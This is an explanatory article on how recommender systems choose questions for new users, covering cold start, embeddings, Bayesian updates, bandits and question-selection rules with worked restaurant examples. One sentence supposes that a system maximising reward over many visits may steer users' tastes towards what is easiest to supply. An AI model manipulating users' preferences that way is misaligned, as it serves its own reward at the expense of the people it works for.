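# How recommender systems choose questions for new users, and the risks of manipulation and over-personalisation

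## What does a recommender need to know about a new user?

A recommender system is software that predicts how much a person will like each item in a catalogue and shows the most promising ones first. Online shops, music and video services, news sites and travel guides all use them. The predictions are based mainly on records of behaviour, such as what people have bought, rated, played to the end or skipped. A new user has no such record, but the system must still recommend something. Researchers call this problem cold start, and it is why many services ask new users questions.

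*Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "cold start" to new items and new platforms as well as new users, but only new users can answer questions. According to the paper, companies care about the problem because new users tend to leave if the first suggestions are irrelevant.

A visitor to an unfamiliar town opens a restaurant app for the first time to find dinner. The app has thousands of other diners' opinions but none from this visitor. A local resident can quickly work out what a stranger likes before suggesting a place. Christakopoulou, Radlinski and Hofmann (2016), in *Towards Conversational Recommender Systems*, chose restaurants for their study because people handle this task well and software mostly does not.

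Collaborative filtering, the most common technique in the field, relies on those opinions. *Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) describes its basic form, in which the system compares a user's ratings with everybody else's, finds the most similar people and recommends what they liked. The method requires no understanding of food. If the visitor had used the app at home and praised the same three noodle bars as a few hundred other people, the app could look up where those people ate when they came to this town. Without any ratings from the visitor, the app can't tell which other diners have similar tastes. Recommenders that compare the descriptions of items have the same problem, since they look for restaurants resembling the ones a user has already liked.

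A recommender may need several ratings from a new user before personalising helps. GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group behind the film site MovieLens, tested three standard algorithms on users for whom it had hidden all but a few ratings. According to GroupLens' *recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult*, even the best algorithm needed two or three ratings on most measures to beat a plain list of the highest-rated films. It needed at least four to beat a version of that list adjusted for generous and harsh raters. The weakest algorithm needed 13 to predict more accurately than the plain average. The test used ratings from the site's archive, so better-chosen questions might do better.

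### Popular items, behaviour or questions

The app can show the visitor the restaurants that most people like, watch what the visitor does, or ask questions.

Recommending popular items requires no effort from the visitor, and the GroupLens test shows that this approach is hard to beat at first. But it ignores individual tastes, so a vegetarian may get the town's favourite steakhouse. Popularity also reinforces itself. Rashid and colleagues warned that when a sign-up page asks newcomers to rate popular films, those films get even more ratings and more chances to be recommended, until the system becomes a "winner takes all" recommender.

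Observing what users do also requires no effort from them, but it takes time, and how much depends on the product. Somebody who scrolls through short videos produces dozens of signals in a few minutes. A visitor using a restaurant recommender eats only one dinner a night, and each wrong guess spoils an evening. Behaviour is also ambiguous because people do not always like what they chose, as Gao, Lei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems*.

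Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them directly, rather than inferring it from behaviour alone. Asking can show in half a minute what behaviour would take a week to reveal, provided the user knows the answer and is willing to give it.

In practice, services combine all three. Netflix invites new members to pick a few titles they like, and anyone who skips this step starts with a diverse and popular set. Once members start watching, their viewing record supersedes their initial choices. TikTok (2023) describes much the same sequence for its video feed, with categories such as pets or travel in place of titles. The opening questions matter only briefly on services like these, but an app used by a visitor with three nights in town may learn little beyond the answers to them.

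### The price of a question

Each question takes some of the user's time and patience. MovieLens used to make every newcomer rate 15 films. GroupLens' *onboarding new users in recommender systems* reports that this took more than five minutes and that some people gave up before reaching the home page. The group then let newcomers choose between clusters of similar films instead, which took less than half the time. Users found the first recommendations more useful, although the predicted ratings were slightly less accurate.

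Years earlier, Rashid and colleagues had counted drop-outs on the same site during a ten-day experiment in which newcomers had to rate ten films. Of the 351 people who joined, 49 (14%) gave up before the end. Some of them would presumably have left anyway, and the experiment had no group that could skip the ratings, so 14% is an upper limit on the share who left because of the questions.

A question can also be a waste of effort. Rashid and colleagues give the examples of asking whether somebody likes vanilla ice cream, which nearly everyone does, and whether they liked Burkina Faso, which few people have visited. The restaurant app has a worse version of the second problem because the visitor hasn't eaten anywhere in town, so it has to describe each place well enough for the visitor to say yes or no.

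Bad questions lead new users to give up. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) studies the screen where new users of YouTube Music pick artists they like. A user can press "Done" at any point, and may decide the exercise isn't worth their time after seeing a run of near-identical or unfamiliar artists. Since people go through this process only once, the service can't try again with better questions. The risk was serious enough that the team built simulated users so they could test new question strategies on fewer real ones.

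Answering questions also takes away some of a new user's privacy. A restaurant app can sensibly ask whether a visitor avoids pork or alcohol, needs a ramp at the door or wants to spend less than fifteen euros, but the answers hint at religion, disability and income. The visitor loses this privacy even if the dinner turns out badly.

In *User Effort vs. Accuracy in Rating-based Elicitation*, Cremonesi, Garzotto and Turrin (2012) tried to measure the burden of rating more films separately from the benefit. To isolate the burden, they promised 60 people personalised film recommendations but gave them all the same five popular films. Those who had rated ten films beforehand were less satisfied overall than those who had rated five, although with so few participants the difference is only weakly significant. Next, 900 people rated 5, 10 or 20 films and received recommendations based on their ratings.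 They found the recommendations most relevant after ten ratings, but overall satisfaction hardly varied.

The decline at twenty ratings is puzzling, because in the team's simulations accuracy kept rising beyond ten ratings, only more slowly. Perhaps tired people judge more harshly, but the experiment cannot show whether this is the reason. It does suggest that most of the benefit comes from the early ratings, and the team's rule of thumb is that ten are enough.

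Some people will answer more questions. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, paid online workers to find a given product by answering questions with yes, no or not sure. When the system silently corrected their mistakes, participants answered an average of 11 questions per product, with a median of 7. When it took their answers at face value, they answered an average of 21, with a median of 14. A typical answer took about five seconds or less. Fatigue was the reason for stopping in 14% of cases with the corrections and 34% without them.

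These participants were paid, had a definite target and saw a new page of sixteen products after every answer, so they could see their progress. A hungry visitor on a pavement has less reason to persist. For unpaid new users, it is fairly safe to plan for about five questions and treat ten as a generous allowance.

### A map of tastes and a starting guess

Five answers cannot cover a thousand restaurants one by one, so the app uses earlier users' ratings to apply what it learns about one restaurant to others. From those ratings, a modern collaborative filter learns an embedding, a map that gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, so that likely matches score high. A restaurant's list is called its item vector, and a diner's list is called a taste vector. To predict how well the two fit, the system multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds up the results, which gives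 the inner product.

Suppose the map has two dimensions, one for spicy food and one for formal surroundings. A diner who loves spice and mildly dislikes formality might have the taste vector (2, −1). A Thai canteen at (1.5, −1) then scores 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 4, and a hotel dining room at (−0.5, 2) scores −3. Real embeddings have more dimensions, and nobody labels them in advance. Training finds the dimensions that best account for the ratings, and some have no obvious name.

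When the visitor opens the app, it already has the restaurants' vectors but not the visitor's. It only needs a taste vector accurate enough to rank the town's restaurants, so a question is worth asking to the extent that the answer helps estimate that vector.

The app can also learn from earlier users, whose taste vectors show which tastes are common, which are rare and which tend to go together. This gives it a starting estimate of the visitor's tastes, with some uncertainty, which statisticians call a prior. The estimate might be that the visitor's tastes are probably fairly average but could be quite far from it. A system that acts on the prior alone will roughly just show popular restaurants. Zhang and colleagues also describe recent work that uses language models' general knowledge to fill in what the records lack.

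After each answer, the recommender updates its estimate of the visitor's tastes and the uncertainty around it. The result is called the posterior. If the visitor likes the sound of the Thai canteen, the estimate moves towards spicy and informal, and the range of plausible tastes narrows for those qualities. It hardly narrows for unrelated tastes, such as a fondness for oysters. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, determines how much the estimate and its uncertainty should change. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next question.

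### Learning while choosing

The app still has to decide what to ask about or recommend next, and it learns only from the options it tries. Mathematicians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandits", an old nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts, picks one each round and sees only what that machine pays. In a recommender, the machines are the options (restaurants, or questions about restaurants), and the payout, or reward, is a sign that the user liked what they were shown.

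Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe the difficulty as a balance between staying with the option that has paid best so far and trying others that might pay more. Exploitation means the former and exploration the latter. The usual yardstick for success is regret, the reward a learner gives up by not having known the best option from the start. If the best option pays μ* on average and the learner's choice on round t pays μ(t) on average, then the regret after T rounds is

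T × μ* − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)].

Suppose the visitor stays five nights, and one restaurant would please them with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5. If they eat three dinners at the better restaurant and two at the other, their expected regret is 5 × 0.8 − (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.6 pleasant dinners.

A diner who always chooses the restaurant that has seemed best so far may never return to the better one if it has an off night on the first visit, and so may never learn that it is better. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the failure of this greedy strategy to motivate deliberate exploration. Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, two widely used rules, explore most where uncertainty is greatest.

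The same work gives the best regret that any method can guarantee in the plain bandit problem. It grows in proportion to √(AT), where A is the number of options and T the number of rounds. For a thousand restaurants and ten rounds, this comes to 100, ignoring constants. A user can lose at most ten dinners in ten rounds, so the guarantee is useless at cold start. It is this weak because a plain bandit treats its options as unrelated and has to try each one separately. An embedding relates them, so an answer about the Thai canteen also counts for every restaurant near it on the map, which makes a budget of five questions workable.

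A standard bandit also assumes that choosing an option does not change it. A slot machine's odds stay the same whichever machines the gambler plays. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the problem as having "no state whatsoever". Bandits are the simplest case of reinforcement learning, which means training a system to maximise reward over a sequence of actions, including the later effects of each action. In the general case, an action can change the situation in which the next one takes place. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, treats a bandit as an environment with a single state that always leads back to itself.

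For the restaurant app, the bandit assumption means that recommending ramen tonight doesn't change how much the visitor likes ramen tomorrow. That is often close enough to true, but tastes do change with experience, and a system that learns to maximise reward over many visits may gain by steering the visitor's tastes towards whatever is easiest to supply. Over-personalisation is a separate danger that arises even if tastes never change. The system fits its recommendations so closely to a profile based on little data that a visitor who once said yes to noodles sees little else.

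## How does one answer inform guesses about thousands of items?

An answer about one restaurant affects the predictions for all the others because it updates the visitor's taste vector, which is used to calculate every predicted score. Christakopoulou, Radlinski and Hofmann built their restaurant recommender on a widely used model of this kind, probabilistic matrix factorisation. The matrix is a table with a row for each diner and a column for each restaurant, and most of its cells are empty. Factorising it means rebuilding it from two much smaller tables, one of taste vectors and one of item vectors.

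### What the model assumes

Each cell of the table stands for an affinity, meaning how strongly one diner likes one restaurant. For diner i and restaurant j, the 2016 model sets

affinity = αᵢ + βⱼ + uᵢ · vⱼ

where uᵢ is the diner's taste vector, vⱼ is the restaurant's item vector and the dot stands for their inner product. The user bias αᵢ is high for people who like most places, and the item bias βⱼ is high for places that most people like.

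A user bias raises all of one diner's scores by the same amount, so it cannot change the order in which that diner sees restaurants. It still helps the system interpret answers, because a yes from someone who says yes to everything is weak evidence of any specific taste.

The model is probabilistic because it attaches uncertainty to each of these numbers. *Combating the Cold Start User Problem in Model Based Collaborative Filtering* (2017) states the usual assumptions. Before training, each number in a taste or item vector has a Gaussian prior, a bell curve centred on zero. Each observed rating equals the model's prediction plus Gaussian noise, which covers moods, careless clicks and anything about the dinner that the vectors miss. Gaussians are used mostly for convenience. A Gaussian prior combined with a Gaussian measurement gives a Gaussian posterior, so the system can store its full estimate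 of a diner's tastes, including the uncertainty, as a list of averages and a small table of variances and covariances.

### Learning the map from past diners

The system learns the vectors offline, before the visitor arrives, by looking for the values that make the logged ratings most probable. Leaving the biases aside, this comes down to minimising

sum of (rating − uᵢ · vⱼ)² over the observed cells + λ × (sum of the squared lengths of all the vectors)

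The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the vectors short, so that the model does not infer extreme tastes for a diner with only two ratings. If all the priors have the same variance, λ is the noise variance divided by that prior variance.

One standard method, alternating least squares, holds the restaurant vectors fixed and finds each diner's vector by ordinary regression. It then holds the diner vectors fixed, solves for the restaurant vectors, and repeats. The problem can have several local optima, so the method may not find the best solution.

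The sum covers only the few cells with data. *Matchbox* (Stern, Herbrich and Graepel, 2009) describes a recommender built at Microsoft and tested on Netflix ratings, where about 1.2% of the cells had an entry. But the model has far fewer numbers to learn than the table has cells. Ten thousand diners and a thousand restaurants make ten million cells, while a map with ten dimensions needs 110,000 numbers plus the biases. Because one short taste vector has to account for everything a diner liked, restaurants that the same people like end up close together, as *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (Zou, Chen and Kanoulas, 2020) notes.

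More dimensions can describe finer distinctions, but they need more data. In *Towards Recommendation Systems with Real-World Constraints*, Christakopoulou (2018) tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions in a related system that learned about users and films as it went along. Two dimensions worked best on a small MovieLens data set, and twenty worked best on Netflix data with about ten times as many ratings.

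### Why a new user starts as the average past user

The visitor's row in the table is empty, so the 2016 system starts from the average of the taste vectors and biases it has learned for past diners. With the zero-centred prior from training, the inner product would be zero for every restaurant, and the item biases alone would determine the ranking. The paper's abstract reports "dramatic benefits" from starting with embeddings learned offline.

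The average is a sensible guess if the visitor resembles a random draw from the same population, because no other single vector has a smaller expected squared error. Since the inner product is linear, the average diner's score for a restaurant equals the average of all past diners' predicted scores for it, including those of people who have never been there. The visitor's first list therefore ranks restaurants by their predicted popularity among all past diners.

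A system can choose a more specific starting point than the average past user. Matchbox can also use descriptions such as age and gender, so a newcomer starts closer to people with the same description, though the newcomer has to reveal it. The average past user may be a good first guess, but it isn't necessarily the easiest one to correct. Meta-learning, which *Neural Interactive Collaborative Filtering* (Zou, Xia and colleagues, 2020) describes, instead picks the starting values that give good predictions after a small update on a few ratings.

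### Working through one answer

The update is easiest to see in a simplified model with no biases, known item vectors and answers that count as numbers. Suppose the app's belief about the taste vector u is Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ. It asks about a restaurant with vector v and hears r, which equals v · u plus noise of variance σ². Bayes' theorem multiplies two curves, the prior and the probability of hearing r from a diner with tastes u. Both are exponentials of quadratic expressions, so multiplying them adds the exponents, and the sum is again quadratic. Collecting its terms gives a new Gaussian with

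Σ_new⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + v vᵀ / σ²

μ_new = Σ_new (Σ⁻¹ μ + r v / σ²)

The inverse of a covariance is a precision, which is large when uncertainty is small. In the first line, the answer adds precision only in the direction of v. In the second, the new mean combines the old mean and the answer, weighted by their precisions. Because the updates only add terms, the order of the answers doesn't matter. Christakopoulou lists the same calculation, with σ² = 1, for a standard bandit algorithm. *Interactive Graph Convolutional Filtering* (2023) describes a more recent system that still keeps a Gaussian belief about each user.

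An example map has two axes, spice and price. A restaurant with a high second number is expensive, and a diner with a high second number likes expensive restaurants. The average past diner is at (0.2, −0.4), mildly fond of spice and mildly put off by high prices. The app uses that point as its first guess for the visitor, with a variance of 1 for each taste, no correlation between them and a noise variance of 1.

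The app asks about item A at (0, 2), an expensive restaurant with moderately spicy food. The predicted affinity is 0 × 0.2 + 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8, so the app predicts that a no is more likely than a yes. The visitor says yes, which the app codes as +1.

A has no spice component, so the answer leaves the spice estimate at 0.2 and its variance at 1. For price, the answer suggests that twice the visitor's taste is about 1, which makes the taste about 0.5. This evidence has a precision of 2² = 4, and the prior value of −0.4 has a precision of 1. The weighted average is

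(1 × (−0.4) + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.32

and the variance falls from 1 to 1/5 = 0.2. The visitor's estimated taste vector is now (0.2, 0.32).

The app has never asked about item B, an expensive and fairly spicy restaurant at (1, 2). Its predicted affinity rose from 1 × 0.2 + 2 × (−0.4) = −0.6 to 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.32 = 0.84. The variance of that prediction fell from 1² × 1 + 2² × 1 = 5 to 1² × 1 + 2² × 0.2 = 1.8. The same arithmetic works for any other restaurant on the map, such as a cheap, spicy canteen (C) or a very spicy place with average prices (D).

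| Restaurant | Vector | Predicted affinity before | After | Variance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, asked about | (0, 2) | −0.80 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.8 |
| B, expensive and spicy | (1, 2) | −0.60 | 0.84 | 5 | 1.8 |
| C, cheap and spicy | (1, −1) | 0.60 | −0.12 | 2 | 1.2 |
| D, very spicy, average price | (2, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4 | 4 |

The canteen has gone from first place to last, and B has gone from third to first. For any restaurant with vector x, the change in its predicted affinity is

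(xᵀ Σ v) / (vᵀ Σ v + σ²) × (r − v · μ)

The last factor, the surprise, is the answer minus the prediction, which was 1 − (−0.8) = 1.8. The first factor measures how closely the affinity for x varies with the affinity for the restaurant in the question. It is 4/5 for B, −2/5 for C and 0 for D. Answering no to A would have given a surprise of only −0.2 and moved the price estimate only to −0.48. The app can apply this formula to thousands of restaurants almost instantly.

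The result depends heavily on the assumed noise. With a noise variance of 4, the same yes would bring the price estimate only to 0.05 and its variance to 0.5. Restoring the user bias also weakens the answer's effect on the price estimate, because the visitor may simply be easy to please. If that bias has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the price estimate rises to 0.2 instead of 0.32, and the estimated bias rises to 0.3.

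If the prior includes correlations between tastes, an answer about one taste also changes the estimates of others. Suppose past diners who enjoy expensive restaurants also tend to enjoy spice, with a correlation of 0.5. The yes to A then raises the spice estimate from 0.2 to 0.56, which raises the predicted rating for restaurant D even though the question was about price. Stern and colleagues gave up this benefit in Matchbox by treating every component as independent in the prior, which requires storing only two numbers per component and makes the calculations efficient.

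### Yes and no are not measurements

Coding a yes as +1 can lower the app's estimate of how much a visitor likes a restaurant, even when the yes confirms that estimate. Suppose the app already predicts an affinity of 3 for restaurant A, with a variance of 4. If the visitor says yes, the update lowers the prediction to 1.4, because +1 is less than 3.

The 2016 model handles yes/no answers differently, using the approach of Matchbox, the model it is based on. It takes a yes to mean only that the affinity plus noise was above zero, and a no to mean that it was below. The yes therefore raises the prediction of 3 only to about 3.3, because a yes was already likely.

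In the main example, the threshold rule moves the visitor's price estimate from −0.4 to about 0.53 and reduces its variance from 1 to about 0.43. The linear version reduced the variance to 0.2, which overstates how much the app has learned, because a yes shows only which side of the threshold the visitor is on, not how far from it.

The more realistic rule makes the arithmetic harder. A yes cuts away most of one side of the bell curve and leaves a lopsided shape that no longer has a simple formula. The usual remedy is to replace it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, which gives the figures of 0.53 and 0.43. Matchbox does this with expectation propagation. It can take ratings one at a time, so a single pass through the data is enough and a new answer takes effect immediately.

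### Should an answer move the restaurants too?

The example treats the restaurants' positions as certain. *Interactive Collaborative Filtering* (Zhao, Zhang and Wang, 2013) studied a system that refines its predictions as a user responds to each recommendation. According to Christakopoulou, the method keeps the item vectors from offline training fixed and learns only the user's vector during the session. If answers are treated as numbers, the update is exact and takes little computation, because a ten-dimensional map requires only ten averages and a ten-by-ten table for each visitor.

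The 2016 model by Christakopoulou, Radlinski and Hofmann updates all user and item parameters after every round of feedback, which Zou, Chen and Kanoulas single out as the difference from earlier work. The item vectors move too because restaurant A's position might rest on a handful of clicks. If a visitor who seems to dislike high prices says yes to A, the visitor may be less thrifty than the app estimated, or A may belong lower on the price axis.

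The model divides the surprise between these explanations according to how uncertain it is about each. Suppose A's price coordinate of 2 has a variance of 0.1 because many past diners have clicked on A. In a first-order version of the linear calculation, the visitor's yes moves that coordinate to about 1.99, while the visitor's price taste still moves by about 0.7. The two designs should therefore behave similarly in a five-question session about well-known restaurants. Letting item coordinates move matters more for restaurants with few records.

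It also makes the inference harder, because the model has to estimate two unknown numbers from their product. If the product is about 1, then 1 × 1 fits as well as (−1) × (−1), so the posterior has two separate peaks. One Gaussian stretched over both would be very wide and centred on values that fit badly. Stern and colleagues therefore use an approximation that settles on one peak. They acknowledge an undesirable side effect: great uncertainty about an item can produce a large drop in uncertainty about the user, when an answer about an uncertain item should reveal less. This is a problem for any recommender that uses its uncertainty to decide what to ask next.

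*Efficient Thompson Sampling for Online Matrix-Factorization Recommendation* (Kawale, Bui and colleagues, 2015) instead uses a particle filter, which keeps many candidate versions of the unknown numbers and gives more weight to those that fit each new observation.

### What the map cannot express

Training can only find tastes that affected the choices recorded in the logs. If no past diner's choices depended on step-free access, or too few did for training to give it a dimension, the map has no axis for it. If a visitor who uses a wheelchair then says no to restaurant A because of the stairs, the linear update lowers the price estimate to −0.48 and cuts its variance to 0.2. The app now assigns a higher probability to the visitor disliking expensive restaurants, and it has no record of the problem with stairs.

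The 2016 team built its map from search logs, treating each click as a like. But people may click on the most expensive restaurant in town only because they are curious about the menu. If enough of them do, the model overestimates how much the average diner likes that restaurant, and every new user starts with that estimate. A new user's answers can correct their own vector, but a few answers will do little to correct a map built from thousands of clicks.

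The inner product is also limited because it makes predicted liking rise or fall steadily along each axis. The yes to A pushed the cheap canteen to the bottom of the list, although plenty of people enjoy both a grand dinner and a cheap bowl of noodles. Such people are hard to place on a single price axis, as are those who want mid-priced food and dislike both extremes. Extra dimensions can help if the logs contain enough data to estimate them. Zou, Xia and colleagues replace the linear model with a neural network that takes the user's past ratings as input. The network beat the existing methods they compared it with on three sets of film ratings, but it lacks the explicit means and variances that make the Gaussian update easy to inspect.

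A system that starts every user at the average has the most trouble with users far from it. Suppose a visitor's true price taste is 3. Under the prior, which has mean −0.4 and variance 1, only about one person in 3,000 would be that fond of expensive restaurants. One yes to A moves the estimate to 0.53 under the threshold rule, only about a quarter of the way to 3. The linear version has a further weakness, because its variance shrinks by the same amount whatever the answer, so even a wildly unexpected reply reduces the app's uncertainty.

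The average can also match no actual diner. If half of past diners love spice (+2) and half hate it (−2), the app starts the visitor at 0. A wide prior variance helps because the first answer about spice can then move the estimate a long way, but a single bell curve still puts most of its probability in the empty middle. Some of the algorithms that Christakopoulou compares sort users into clusters and move each user to the nearest cluster as answers come in, which suits a divided population better. The 2016 team kept the single average and tested it on simulated users with distinct types of taste.

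## How does the system choose the next question?

After the visitor says yes to restaurant A, the app can ask about B (expensive and spicy), C (the cheap, spicy canteen) or D (very spicy, average prices). Any answer will update the taste vector in the same way, but some answers will improve the final list much more than others. A selection rule scores each possible question and picks the one with the highest score. Early rules scored questions by how likely people were to have an answer, and later ones by how useful the answer would be.

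### Popular and divisive items

Rashid and colleagues compared several scores for MovieLens in 2002. The simplest was popularity, the number of ratings a film already had. Newcomers can usually rate popular films, but some of these, like vanilla ice cream, please nearly everyone. To find films that divide opinion, the group calculated the entropy of each film's ratings,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the film's ratings that gave it k stars. Entropy measures in bits how unpredictable a rating is. It is zero if everyone gives the same rating and reaches 2.32 bits if all five ratings are equally common.

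Entropy alone proved unusable. In a pilot by Rashid and colleagues, two users each had to look through several hundred films to find ten they could rate. The formula doesn't account for how many people have seen a film, and it doesn't adjust for small samples, so a film with only five ratings, one at each level, gets the maximum score.

The group therefore multiplied entropy by popularity, which stands in for the probability that a newcomer has seen the film. The product approximates how many bits of information the system can expect to gain by showing the film. A film that 40% of people have seen, with an entropy of 1.5 bits, yields 0.6 bits on average. One that 2% have seen yields less than 0.05 bits, however divisive it is. Popularity varied so much between films that the ranking depended almost entirely on it, so for the live test the group multiplied entropy by the logarithm of the number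 of ratings instead.

These rankings are the same for every newcomer. The group also tried an adaptive rule that used a newcomer's first ratings to choose films that tend to have been seen by the same people as the films already rated. Newcomers recognised many of them, but the extra ratings did little to improve accuracy. The group's explanation is that someone who has seen one *Star Trek* film has probably seen and liked the rest, so the system could have predicted those ratings from the first one.

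### Interviews built as decision trees

A decision tree picks each question based on the user's earlier answers. *Bootstrapping recommender system and method*, a Yahoo patent (Koren, Lempel and Golbandi, 2013), describes how to build one from past users' ratings. The computer starts with all users in one group. For each candidate film, it splits the group into people who like the film, people who hate it and people who have not rated it. It then predicts ratings for the whole catalogue from the averages within each subgroup and measures the error against the real ratings. The film whose split gives the smallest error becomes the first question, and the computer repeats the search inside each subgroup. In the patent's example, the interview opens with *The Royal Tenenbaums*, and the system asks users who like it about *Armageddon* next.

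The tree chooses questions that minimise prediction error, which is closer to what a recommender needs than choosing questions whose answers are hard to predict. It also has a separate branch for "unknown", so the system can still learn from the fact that a user hasn't seen a film. Each branch has its own averages, so a tree handles a divided population better than a single bell curve does.

The groups shrink quickly, though. If the answers split evenly, five questions divide 10,000 past users into 243 groups of about 41 people, few of whom will have rated any given film. Koren and colleagues compensate by pulling each group's average towards the prediction for the larger group it came from:

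prediction = (sum of the group's ratings + λ × parent's prediction) / (number of the group's ratings + λ)

They suggest a λ of about 200. With that value, if 50 people in a group rate a film 4.5 on average and the parent group's prediction is 3.5, the group's prediction is only 3.7.

### What an answer is worth

An answer can teach the system a good deal about a user and still be useless, if the system would have recommended the same thing anyway. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats asking as a decision with costs and benefits. Let P be the system's current belief about the user, and V(P) the expected utility of the best recommendation it could make on that belief. The expected value of information of a question q is then

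EVOI(q) = Σ Pr(r | q, P) × V(P after r) − V(P)

where the sum runs over the possible answers r. A question is worth asking if this value exceeds its cost, which includes the user's time and mental effort.

In the worked example, the app would now recommend B, with a predicted affinity of 0.84. Suppose it can ask one more question before recommending one of the four restaurants. A strong liking for D would raise the spice estimate and put D first, while a strong dislike would put A first. Averaged over all possible answers about D in the linear model, the top-ranked restaurant's predicted affinity is 1.29, a gain of 0.45. The average gain is 0.38 for asking about the canteen and only 0.15 for asking about B, the current favourite. An answer about B moves the predictions for B and D almost equally, so it hardly ever changes which of them is ahead. The canteen has no real chance of coming first,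 but an answer about it separates a taste for spice from a taste for high prices.

This calculation looks only one question ahead, and Boutilier gives an example where that fails. A safe option is worth about 0.75 to the user. Six other outcomes form a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes (worth about 0.95 each) and cares little for the other four (about 0.05 each), but the system doesn't know which two the user loves. Each risky decision leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, so before any questions it is worth about 0.35. If the user confirms loving one particular outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the best risky decision is worth about 0.725, still less than the safe option. No single answer can change the recommendation, so the calculation gives every question a value of zero and the system asks nothing. But with reliable answers, two or three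 questions would identify the pair and raise the value to about 0.95, minus 0.02 for each question.

Boutilier's remedy is to plan the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for a sequence of choices that depend on a hidden fact. The hidden fact here is the user's utility function, which stays fixed throughout. The system can ask a question, which costs c(q), or make a recommendation, which ends the process. The best achievable value from a belief P is

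V*(P) = max { V(P), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ × Σ Pr(r | q, P) × V*(P after r) ] }

where γ, a number just below 1, discounts what comes later. Because V* appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of the best questions that could follow it.

Solving this exactly is infeasible because beliefs about tastes vary continuously, so Boutilier approximated the solution. With only four outcomes and six possible decisions, the main calculation took more than three hours on a 2002 computer, although choosing a question afterwards took a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was also loose enough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

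Even looking one step ahead takes a lot of computation, because the system has to update its belief and rank the catalogue again for every possible answer to every possible question. With a thousand restaurants and two possible answers about each, that means two million predicted scores, which a modern computer can manage quickly. With a million products, it means two trillion. Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin applied the idea to rating-based recommenders in *Active Collaborative Filtering*. They found that doing it live took too much computation, so they moved much of the work offline. More recently, Martin, Boutilier and colleagues developed versions that don't need an explicit probabilistic model of the user, in *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*.

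### The seven rules compared in 2016

Christakopoulou, Radlinski and Hofmann used rules that take less computation. For each restaurant j, the rules need only the predicted affinity mⱼ, its variance sⱼ² and the item vector vⱼ, all of which the model already has.

The greedy rule is to ask about the restaurant with the highest mⱼ. This makes sense if the question doubles as a recommendation, but the answers may keep confirming the app's existing estimates. Random choice doesn't use the estimates and serves as a baseline. The maximum variance rule is to ask about the restaurant with the highest sⱼ², where the prediction is least certain, whether or not the visitor is likely to enjoy it.

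Two of the rules depend only on the length of the item vector. A restaurant with a long vector gets very high predictions for some diners and very low ones for others, so an answer about it should reveal a lot. A restaurant with a vector near zero gets much the same prediction for everybody, apart from the biases, so an answer about it should reveal very little. This makes the smallest-vector rule a useful check on the reasoning. Before the first question in the example, the largest-vector and maximum variance rules agree, because with equal, uncorrelated uncertainty in every direction the variance is proportional to the squared length. They disagree after the answer about A. B still has the longest vector, but most of its length lies along the price axis, where the app has already learned a good deal.

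Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus for uncertainty to the prediction. In the version for plain bandits in Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, the score of an option is

average reward so far + √(α ln t / number of times tried)

where t is the round and α sets how much to explore. An untried option gets an infinite score, so this version would have to ask about all thousand restaurants once before it could begin to choose. A recommender with an embedding can use the posterior's standard deviation as the bonus, which is finite from the start. With a bonus of one standard deviation, B scores 0.84 + 1.34 = 2.18 and D scores 0.40 + 2.00 = 2.40, so the app asks about D.

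With Thompson sampling, the system draws one taste vector from the posterior and asks about the restaurant that best suits those tastes. Each restaurant's chance of selection therefore equals the current probability that it is the visitor's favourite among the candidates. D scores higher than B whenever the drawn taste for spice is more than twice the drawn taste for high prices, which happens in about 37% of draws. If the canteen is also a candidate, it comes first in 12% of draws, and D's share falls to 31%. Drawing each restaurant's score separately would be simpler, but D would then beat B in 43% of draws, because the two scores would no longer depend on the same drawn taste for spice.

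### Information gain and binary search

Information gain measures how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the whole taste vector. The entropy of a Gaussian belief depends on the determinant of its covariance, and the update from the previous section divides that determinant by 1 + sⱼ²/σ², where σ² is the noise variance. The gain is therefore

½ ln(1 + sⱼ²/σ²)

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For D, the determinant falls from 0.2 to 0.04, a gain of 0.80 nats, compared with 0.51 for B. In this linear model, the gain rises with the variance, so ranking questions by gain gives the same order as ranking them by variance. The two orders can differ when some answers are noisier than others.

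The figure for D is also too high for a real yes/no question, because the answer can provide at most ln 2 nats (about 0.69) of information. The linear model doesn't include this limit.

Generalised binary search works directly with yes and no. Zou and colleagues use it in their question-based recommender, which asks whether the user wants a product connected with some term, such as cotton. The system assigns each remaining product d a probability π(d) of being the one the user wants, and picks the term e that minimises

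| Σ π(d) over products with e − Σ π(d) over products without e |

A perfect yes-or-no question divides the probability equally between its two answers. If every answer were reliable and every split perfect, ten questions could identify one product among 1,024. The system can choose a question based only on how it divides the probability, without identifying the most promising products.

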